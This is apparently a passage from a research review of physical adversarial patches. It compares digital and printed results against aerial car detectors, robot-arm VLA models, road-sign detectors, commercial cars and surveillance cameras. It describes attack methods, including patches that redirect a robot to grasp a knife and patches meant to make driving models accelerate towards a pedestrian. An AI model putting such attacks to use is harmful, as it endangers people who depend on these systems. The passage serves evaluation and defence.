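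| Position | Objectness reduction, optimised without and with weather | mAP, optimised without and with weather |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 64.09% and 54.44% | 7.07% and 6.38% |
| Around the car | 78.02% and 71.80% | 9.52% and 6.57% |
| Left and right only | 62.43% and 59.36% | 13.50% and 12.28% |

A patch can reduce objectness more on average and still hide fewer cars. Suppose a detector gives each of ten cars an objectness score of 0.9 and reports those that score at least 0.5. One patch reduces six of the scores to zero and leaves four at 0.9. The average reduction is 60%, but the detector still finds four cars. A second patch reduces every score to 0.45. The average reduction is only 50%, but the detector finds none. mAP is more complicated because it uses many thresholds and counts false detections, but a patch with a smaller average effect on objectness can likewise cause a larger drop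 in mAP.

Woo and Lee conclude that weather simulation doesn't help and may do harm. They prefer objectness as the measure because the patch was optimised to lower it. But for someone assessing a detector, whether it still finds the cars matters more than how far the objectness score drops. By that standard, the case against simulated weather is weak, given the mAP results.

The smoothness (TV) penalty had a larger effect. For the strips around the car, optimised with weather, the objectness reduction was 33.18% without the penalty, 80.79% at a weight of 1, 79.37% at 2.5 and 47.19% at 40. At the highest weight, the pattern was nearly uniform in colour. The paper describes this as a trade-off between printability and attack strength, but printability can't explain the gain from 33% to 81% because nobody had printed these patches. The penalty may have helped the optimiser find a pattern that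 worked on new images.

### Which patch worked better in print?

For the physical tests, the cameras looked down on a side street from about 40 m and on a car park from a drone at about 60 m. The measure is a ratio, the average objectness score in frames with the patch divided by the average in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means that the average score fell by 75%, so lower is stronger. A dash marks a condition with no result:

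| Place | Patch | Parked, sun | Parked, shade | Moving, sun and shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, one car | Roof | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| Side street, one car | Around the car | 0.429 | – | – |
| Side street, another car | Roof | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| Side street, another car | Around the car | 0.748 | – | – |
| Car park | Roof | 0.509 and 0.746 | 0.208 | – |

Only the test on parked cars in sunlight on the side street compares the two positions directly. The roof patch was stronger on both cars, although the surrounding strips had been stronger in digital tests. Woo and Lee plausibly suggest that this is because the roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, whereas the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car. Small placement errors, a different viewpoint or a blocked strip can change that arrangement.

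The gap between digital and physical results also depended on the patch's position. On the side street, the strips lost much more of their effect in print than the roof patch did. The roof patch's digital reduction of 72.59% corresponds to a ratio of roughly 0.27, close to its printed results there. The strips' digital reduction of 85.51% corresponds to about 0.14, far below their printed ratios of 0.429 and 0.748. The comparison is rough because the digital measure averages the reduction car by car, while the physical one divides two averages.

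The roof patch was less reliable in the car park, where the ratios were 0.509 and 0.746. The paper's headline range of 0.197 to 0.343 covers only the side street. The weakest result, 0.746, is close to the ratio of about 0.71 that a random roof patch produced in the digital tests. A printed random patch in the same car park would have shown whether the optimised pattern had any effect there. The study's plan included a control, but the paper reports no physical result for a random print. The plan also included different optimisation settings, but the physical results don't separate patches optimised with and without weather.

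None of these ratios can be converted into an attack success rate, because the same ratio can result from different numbers of missed detections. A ratio of 0.25 could mean that the score fell to a quarter of its normal value in every frame, in which case the detector may miss the car every time. It could also mean that the score fell to zero in three quarters of the frames and didn't change in the rest, in which case the detector still finds the car a quarter of the time.

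The tests produced 5,225 frames on the side street and 2,126 in the car park. At 25 frames a second, that is about 209 and 85 seconds of video, or less than five minutes in total, showing three cars. The number of independent trials is probably far closer to the number of separate recordings, which the paper doesn't include, than to the number of frames.

The caption for the physical results also cites a 2022 study of the same problem by Du, Chen and colleagues, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. The measurements may come from that study, and a reviewer would need to check this before counting the two papers as independent evidence.

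### Patches that redirect robot arms

Physical tests on VLA models use a stricter definition of success. The robot has to complete a task the attacker chose while the user asks for a different one. Making the robot drop the object or stop moving doesn't count.

*TRAP* attacks models that use chain-of-thought reasoning, which means they produce an intermediate plan before acting. The physical tests used GraspVLA, which predicts a box around the object to be grasped, then a grasp position, then the arm's movements. The user's instruction was "pick up carrot", and the patch was meant to move the box to a knife so that the robot would pick that up instead. The robot was a Franka Panda arm with two fixed cameras, one in front and one at the side.

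In the first test, a 20 cm square patch lay uncovered on the table. A harder version used two 57 by 43 cm patches as tablecloths, each partly covered by objects. One was made by optimising the pixels directly, and the other by the small image-generating network described earlier, which makes smoother patterns.

Ye and colleagues used a different model, GR00T, on a small SO-101 arm. The user asked for a toy bee and the attacker wanted a watch. They compared their method, TRACO, which updates the patch as the robot runs, with an existing method, Action Attack, which uses recordings made in advance. They fixed each patch to the same place on a wall.

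| Patch | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRAP*, 20 cm square | 5 of 15 | 33% | 12% to 62% |
| *TRAP*, tablecloth, direct optimisation | 19 of 50 | 38% | 25% to 53% |
| *TRAP*, tablecloth, image-generating network | 17 of 50 | 34% | 21% to 49% |
| Ye and colleagues, TRACO | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27% to 79% |
| Ye and colleagues, Action Attack | 4 of 15 | 27% | 8% to 55% |

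The intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from the reported counts, assuming independent trials. They are so wide that most comparisons are inconclusive. If TRACO and Action Attack were equally effective, a difference at least as large as theirs would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The two tablecloths performed similarly, but with 50 trials each, either could plausibly be 15 percentage points better. The smoother one hides the attack better with no measurable loss of effectiveness, though a moderate loss remains possible.

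Despite the small samples, these trials are convincing evidence that printed patches can redirect a robot. Without a patch, GR00T picked up the bee in all 15 trials when asked for the bee, and the watch in 14 of 15 when asked for the watch. Ordinary confusion is therefore unlikely to explain the eight trials with the patch in which it was asked for the bee but picked up the watch. *TRAP* gives no such baseline for its real robot.

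Neither study reports trials with a printed random pattern. Random noise almost never succeeded in simulation, which suggests that a printed version would rarely have produced the chosen action. A printed photograph of a knife would be a stricter control. In some failed trials, GraspVLA placed its box around the patch instead of the knife, and *TRAP* suggests that the optimised pattern may have picked up textures similar to the target object's. The photograph would test how much of the effect comes from showing the model something that looks like its target. Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a toaster for the same purpose.

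Printed words would be another useful comparison. A model that can read might follow a written instruction or look for an object named on a card. This attack relies on the meaning of the words rather than exact pixel values, so the text only has to stay legible after printing and photography. Its success would show that the robot follows text in its surroundings, but not that an optimised pattern can survive the same process, so an evaluator should report the two kinds of attack separately.

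### One wrong step or a whole wrong task?

*TRAP* ran 15 trials with the uncovered patch. The patch redirected at least one reasoning step in 13 of them (87%), but the robot completed the attacker's task and ended up holding the knife in only 5 (33%).

A robot runs its model repeatedly during one task, and the patch has to keep working as the arm moves. If a task had five steps and the patch had an independent 80% chance of controlling each, it would control all five only 33% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but the example shows how a high success rate per step can produce a low one per task. *TRAP* attributes some of its failures to large arm movements, which make the picture too different from those used in the optimisation.

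In simulation, the attack on GraspVLA succeeded in 75.84% of trials on the object arrangements used for optimisation and 75.20% on new ones, compared with 33% on the real robot. The simulation used different patches and five pairs of objects, none of them the carrot and knife used in the physical test, so the difference includes a change of task as well as the effects of printing and photography.

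Ye and colleagues found almost equal success rates in simulation and on a real robot arm. TRACO patches against GR00T succeeded in 50.8% of simulated trials on familiar arrangements and 48.0% on new ones, compared with 53% of 15 trials on the real arm. However, the simulated tasks differed from the physical one, and 15 trials are too few to show that the gap is small.

The physical trials also favour the attacker. In both studies, the attacker had white-box access to the model and calibrated the patch for one installation. Knowing the scene can also help. When Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable decal for each of 24 aerial pictures in simulation, every decal worked on its own picture, but their general-purpose decal worked on only 10 of the 24. The separate decals didn't have to withstand simulated printing or changes of view, so the comparison shows the best that an attacker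 could expect from knowing the scene exactly.

Success also depends on access to the exact model. In simulation, *TRAP* tested patches on closely related versions of the model they were made for, and success rates fell from 48.05% to 18.39% for MolmoAct and from 33.10% to 9.20% for InstructVLA. TRACO patches transferred between two versions of InstructVLA succeeded at most 12.0% of the time. Neither study reports this kind of transfer with a printed patch.

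Rewording the user's instruction can also make a patch fail. *TRAP* reports that rephrasing the instruction in simulation cut the attack's success rate on InstructVLA from 67.4% to 25.1%, but hardly changed it on MolmoAct. Ye and colleagues found a similar fall on InstructVLA, from 72.8% to 19.6%. Each physical success rate comes from a single instruction, so it doesn't show how well the patch would work if people asked for the same object in different words.

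### The results side by side

A dash in the table means the paper doesn't report that item. The digital and physical columns use the same measure only where noted.

| Study and target | Access | Camera | Range of views | Trials | Printed control | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues, RetinaNet, model vehicles | White-box | – | Nearly overhead, equivalent to 21 to 49 m | 21 pairs from 7 positions | None | 12.1% success | 0% success, upper bound 13.3% |
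| Woo and Lee, YOLOv3, roof patch | White-box | Raised camera and drone | About 40 and 60 m | Part of 7,351 frames, separate recordings – | – | Objectness down 72.59% | Average objectness at 0.197 to 0.746 of normal |
| Woo and Lee, YOLOv3, strips around the car | White-box | Raised camera | About 40 m | Part of the same frames | – | Objectness down 85.51% | Average objectness at 0.429 and 0.748 of normal |
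| *TRAP*, GraspVLA, uncovered patch | White-box | Two fixed RealSense D415 cameras | One table, moving arm | 15 | – | 75.84% success on other tasks | 33% success |
| *TRAP*, GraspVLA, tablecloths | White-box | Two fixed RealSense D415 cameras | One table, objects on the patch | 50 for each patch | – | 75.84% success on other tasks | 38% and 34% success |
| Ye and colleagues, GR00T, TRACO patch | White-box | Robot's camera, mounting – | One position on a wall | 15 | No random print, but 15 runs without a patch | 50.8% success on other tasks | 53% success |

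All six rows describe white-box attacks, in only four or five real scenes. The most reliable comparison within a study is between patches in the same place, such as the two on the robot's wall, but even that comparison used only one print of each patch.

The tests by Wei and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, described earlier, found much higher success rates. They also included a printed random pattern as a control, which rarely or never worked. Eykholt and colleagues' road-sign stickers also worked more often, but they weren't compared with a control sticker.

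Part of the difference may come from how much detail of the patch reaches the model. A 2 m decal seen from the air at 5.6 cm per pixel is only about 36 pixels wide, whereas a patch held in front of a nearby person can cover much of the body at far higher resolution. In simulation, the decal's effectiveness fell steeply with altitude, which supports this explanation. To test it fairly, one could photograph one printed patch at several sizes in the frame, with a control of the same size each time, and count each camera position as one trial.

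## Do simulations and laboratory tests predict results on deployed systems?

Most published success rates come from tests on patches pasted digitally into images, and most of the rates for printed patches come from tests on research models that the testers chose and ran themselves. Someone assessing a deployed product has to predict from this evidence how well a simulated patch will work once printed, and how well a printed patch that works against a research model will work against a complete commercial system.

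### Patches rendered onto real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) aims to make digital tests more realistic with a benchmark built from 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. Each sign has its own geometry and lighting settings, so a program can draw any patch on the sign roughly as the patch would have looked in that photograph.

To find the sign's geometry, the program traces its outline, fits an ellipse or a polygon to it, and compares the shape with the type of sign a classifier predicts. If the two don't match, a person corrects the result. The program then computes the homography from four points on the outline. A triangular sign has only three corners, so the program warps its patch with a simpler transform that keeps parallel lines parallel.

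The program adjusts the lighting with two numbers:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the photographed sign, and α is the difference between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5, as they might be at dusk, a black texel becomes 0.1 and a white one becomes 0.5. The same two numbers apply to red, green and blue, so the method reproduces dim light but not the tint of a street lamp. It also doesn't account for the limited range of colours the printer can produce.

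To check the rendering, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes, each with and without a printed patch. They then rendered the patch onto the clean photos and compared it with the photographed patch. Placing the patch with a homography gave about a third less error at its corners than only shifting and resizing it. The typical colour error was 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1. These measurements do not show whether a detector makes the same mistakes on rendered and photographed patches.

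### How far simpler simulations were off

Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors with white-box access, using one patch for each of 11 sign types. They optimised the patches on 50 photographs per type and tested them on others. For comparison, they also made and tested patches in a simpler way common in earlier work, with one clean drawing of each sign, turned by up to 15 degrees and pasted at random onto background pictures. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or gave it the wrong type. Each cell of the table gives the ASR on drawn signs, then on real ones:

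| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 by 25 cm | 73.1%, 39.2% | 88.6%, 38.9% | 56.9%, 28.0% |
| 25 by 51 cm | 88.3%, 56.1% | 91.1%, 52.8% | 72.6%, 38.4% |
| Two of 25 by 51 cm | 99.6%, 82.0% | 100%, 86.1% | 96.4%, 83.5% |

The simpler test overestimated success in every case, by 13 to 50 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for this, because the errors also change how the results rank. With the medium patch, YOLOF looked more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN on drawn signs but less vulnerable on real ones. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the two tests' results across sign types.

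Lighting accounts for part of the difference. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, the ASR rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, presumably because the patch then kept its full contrast in dim photographs. Replacing the homography with a simpler warp had less effect. Adding random colour changes and noise to the optimisation hardly changed the results, which agrees with the printed tests by Cheng and colleagues.

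The paper concludes that clearly visible patches fool an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs. In these results, that figure matches only the smallest patch on DINO, and the largest patches succeeded at least 82% of the time. Hingun and colleagues argue that such large patches would draw attention, but that limits the threat only if somebody notices and removes them before they cause harm.

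The comparison shows that a crude simulation and a better one give different results. This is a good reason to distrust tests on drawn signs, but the better simulation's success rates still need checking against photographs of prints.

### One patch in a reconstructed scene

*AdvScene* made that kind of check. Its program first builds a 3D model of a real scene from ordinary photographs, using 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents the scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, and can show it from camera positions where nobody took a photograph.

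The attacker computes the patch for one view, the anchor view, and the patch then stays fixed. To attach it to the model, the program recolours blobs on the object's surface and adds finer ones for the pattern's detail. Many 3D arrangements would look right from the anchor view, including one where the patch floats in front of the object. The program therefore fits a plane to the visible surface, limits how far the new blobs can move from it, and penalises changes to the rest of the scene in other views.

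For the physical check, the researchers attached a printed patch to each of seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs of each scene from many positions, estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the same view. The target was a Vision Transformer classifier, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The last column shows the result of a simpler method, which warps the flat patch and pastes it onto a render of the clean scene.

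| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
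| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The paper reports 99.30% agreement with the photographs, calculated as 100% minus the difference between the two overall averages, so overestimates in some views can cancel underestimates in others. Within each of the eight rows, AdvScene's success rate differed from the photographed rate by 6.3 points on average, and the pasted patch's rate differed by 19.0. Even if the rates in a row matched exactly, the patch could have succeeded in different views.

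The pasted patch gave the least accurate predictions at close range and steep angles, where the predicted success rate was 60% but the print almost never worked. Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated success by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The pasted patch came closer in both rows but underestimated success. *AdvScene* attributes its overestimates to distant targets covering few pixels, which makes mistakes in the 3D model or the camera's position matter more.

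In photographs taken at angles over 45 degrees, the success rate was near zero within 1 m but 67% from 1 to 3 m. The rows may contain different mixtures of objects, so the table is better for comparing renders with photographs than for predicting how moving the camera changes success.

### From seven scenes to 87

*AdvScene* rendered 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 views of each. Attack success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera turned or moved away. Rolling the camera had less effect than most other changes of view.

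The experiments on single objects also compared versions of EOT, recomputing the patch for each one. Without EOT, patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Sampling geometric changes gave most of the benefit, while sampling only blur, noise and compression, or only camera resolution, gave almost none. Tests with printed patches have rarely made this kind of comparison, and this one also relied on rendered images.

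The *AdvScene* result need not contradict Hingun and colleagues' finding that lighting matters more than geometry, because *AdvScene* changed the views used to optimise the patch, while they changed how the program rendered it during testing. Even their simplest warp put the patch in roughly the right place at the right size.

Penalties on unprintable colours and fine detail had little effect in the same experiments. This is weak evidence about their value on paper, because the renders did not simulate printing.

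The driving results have the weakest support from physical tests. The photographs tested whether a classifier gave a chosen label, whereas the driving scenes tested whether detectors missed a sign. Roadside signs are also usually more than 3 m from a passing car's camera, and beyond 3 m the renders overestimated the patches' success.

### A desert test in which no print worked

An earlier test found a much larger difference between digital and physical results. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, printed patches in several sizes and materials. They put some on the ground and one, measuring 1.2 m square, on the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert. A drone filmed 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 m).

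They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained on general photographs and three trained further on images taken from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. The patches were meant to create false detections on the patches themselves and hide nearby vehicles.

In digital tests, the larger patch lowered AP from 0.71 to 0.02 on the version trained with drone images, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the patch worked mainly by creating false detections and hid few vehicles. Two of the four models were poor targets because their AP was 0.05 or less before any attack.

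Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in the drone footage in which a patch worked as intended. They then checked their procedure for errors. Digital patches still worked when pasted into the desert pictures, so the scenery was not the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced many false detections, while a photograph of a white wall produced none. But the wall is a weak control, because a random print might also have caused false detections.

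The most likely explanation is the size of the patch in the picture. The smaller patch was 160 pixels wide during optimisation. With the field of view from the earlier worked example, a 1.2 m print filmed from 122 m would be about 14 pixels wide in the drone's picture. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that patches do not pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They used expectation over transformation (EOT) for only one patch, with sizes from half to twice the original, and patches in the drone footage appeared far smaller than half size. By contrast, Woo and Lee's printed roof patches lowered a detector's scores from about 40 m away.

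### What a deployed system adds

A patch that works in print still faces obstacles that most laboratory tests leave out. The attacker may not know the model or the camera, and the system may combine camera pictures with radar, lidar or a map. Radar can detect a car that a patch hides from the camera, but it cannot read a speed limit sign, so whether a second sensor helps depends on the attack. A decision rule may also reject an unlikely result, such as a high speed limit on a street that the map lists as residential.

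Many systems also combine several frames before they act. Suppose a car sees a stop sign in 100 frames, divided into 20 groups of five. It accepts the sign if it detects it in at least three frames of any group, and then remembers it until the car has passed. A patch hides the sign in 80% of frames, and the results are independent. The chance that the car detects the sign at least three times in one group is

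$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k}=0.058$$

so the chance that it accepts the sign at some point is 1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰, or about 70%. A patch with an 80% success rate per frame would hide the sign for the whole approach only 30% of the time.

The same rule helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the fake sign fools the detector in only 20% of frames, the car will accept it 70% of the time. A single-frame attack success rate can therefore greatly overstate one attack and understate another on the same system.

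Real frames aren't independent. If a patch either works throughout an approach or fails throughout, looking at more frames offers little protection. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) measured how persistently patches worked across frames on three models that use camera images to make driving decisions and explain them in words. The patches, placed on bus shelters and billboards, were meant to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning into a barrier.

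When Fernandez and colleagues tested patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, patches made for one model gave the attacker's intended result on the others in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames during the critical period. A majority vote over the frames would often fail against errors that frequent. The success rate on another model was 73% to 91% of the rate on the original, and transfer was stronger between models with related image-processing components. An attacker might therefore not need to know exactly which model a car uses. But all these tests were simulated and used no printed patches, so it is uncertain whether the results would hold for printed patches or on deployed systems.

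### Published attacks on commercial cars

The most direct evidence on deployed systems comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial cars. They drove each of 30 combinations three times at 5 miles an hour.

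Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The average success rate was 6.67%, so the other two must have worked in every run. The average in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%.

Three runs give little information about any one combination, since the upper bound on its success rate after three failures is 63%. The combined results are much stronger evidence. If every combination had a true success rate of 51.6%, three failures in a row would occur about 11% of the time, so about three of the 30 combinations would fail in every run, whereas 28 did.

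The paper's main explanation is spatial memorisation. Once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's location and keeps displaying the sign even if it fails to detect it in later frames. To hide a sign, a patch must therefore work for the whole approach, from the moment the car could first recognise the sign. Memorisation makes fake-sign attacks easier, because a fake sign has to fool the system only briefly.

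Memory cannot explain every failed attack, because one car showed no sign of it and still was not fooled by any of them. The cause could be differences between the research models and the commercial one, the car's camera, or an undisclosed decision rule, but testers cannot easily tell which from outside a closed system.

The low speed may also have affected the result. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m before a sign, compared with about two seconds at 30 miles an hour. At the lower speed, a car with memory therefore gets about six times as many frames to recognise a hidden sign. Hiding attacks might therefore work better at normal speed and fake signs worse, although motion blur would also increase.

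Some commercial systems have been less resistant. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes black-box attacks on a car's sign recognition and claims consistent success in real driving conditions. The signs were designed for printing and for use without access to the car's model, which may have given them an advantage over attacks borrowed from research on other models. The car dates from 2019 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the systems in current cars.

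### A patterned shirt and a wrapped car

Two public demonstrations in 2026 reportedly succeeded against surveillance software. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) describes noRecognition, a project by the cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen that is raising money on Kickstarter. Its computer-generated patterns appear on a T-shirt and a Toyota Yaris. Swearingen showed the car at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, where it reportedly fooled surveillance cameras in a demonstration.

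Swearingen says his patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms. Commercial products may use a different model, camera and decision rule, so this does not establish Jalopnik's conclusion that the patterns also fool several of them, including Flock's number-plate cameras. Jalopnik's article gives no success rates, distances, lighting conditions or results for a car with an ordinary patterned wrap. It also does not specify whether the cameras missed the car, misclassified it or misread its number plate.

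A comparison with an unwrapped car would be very important here, because a short demonstration could seem successful even if the pattern did nothing. The same article cites a report from Roseville, California, that the town's Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. At that rate, a camera would misread the plates of three ordinary cars in a row 36% of the time.

The other demonstration used a shirt called Digital Camouflage, by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. According to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026), he used an AI system to try out designs and tested the shirt on an open-source YOLO detector. Weckert says that the saturated colours cause a strong response in the network's early layers and that the overlapping shapes break up the body's outline.

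PetaPixel does not report a success rate, the viewing conditions or the version of YOLO. Bagley and colleagues found that the same patch can affect YOLO models very differently, so the version matters. The claim is plausible because printed patterns have hidden people from YOLO detectors in controlled experiments, but the article gives no comparison with an unoptimised patterned shirt.

### How much protection does the gap give?

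Hartnett and colleagues argue that the gap makes patches impractical, especially when easier methods exist. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it down. Hingun and colleagues suggest that patches may be a smaller threat than earlier research implied. The 28 failures on commercial cars are strong evidence that an attack copied from a paper will usually fail.

However, covering a sign also hides it from human drivers and is more likely to prompt a repair. A patch could fool the machine while people still see an ordinary sign with stickers on it, so the comparison depends on whether the attacker needs the change to go unnoticed.

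The opposing view is that the gap only gives the attacker more work. An average over 30 combinations matters less to an attacker who can test many designs and use the best one. If each design had an independent 6.67% chance of working reliably, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 50% chance of finding one that did. The chance would probably be lower in practice, because real designs are likely to fail for shared reasons, but two combinations worked in every run, so such a search can succeed.

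The difficulty for an attacker depends largely on whether they can test patches on the target system beforehand. Someone who buys the same model of car can try signs on a private road until one works. But a person trying to avoid a surveillance network usually can't see what its cameras recorded, so they may never learn that a pattern has failed. A software update can also make earlier tests useless, since patches often transfer poorly even between closely related versions of a model, as in *TRAP*'s simulations.

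Defences can make attacks even harder, but a defence that works on pasted patches may not work on printed ones. Hingun and colleagues trained detectors on patched images and reduced the smallest patch's ASR to between 0.1% and 12.7%. The largest patch still succeeded 53.6% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 64.3% on YOLOF. All these patches were rendered rather than printed. Results with photographed prints are mixed. Wei and colleagues' retrained detector stopped their existing patches, but the defended detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* still did worst when the camera nearly faced the patch.
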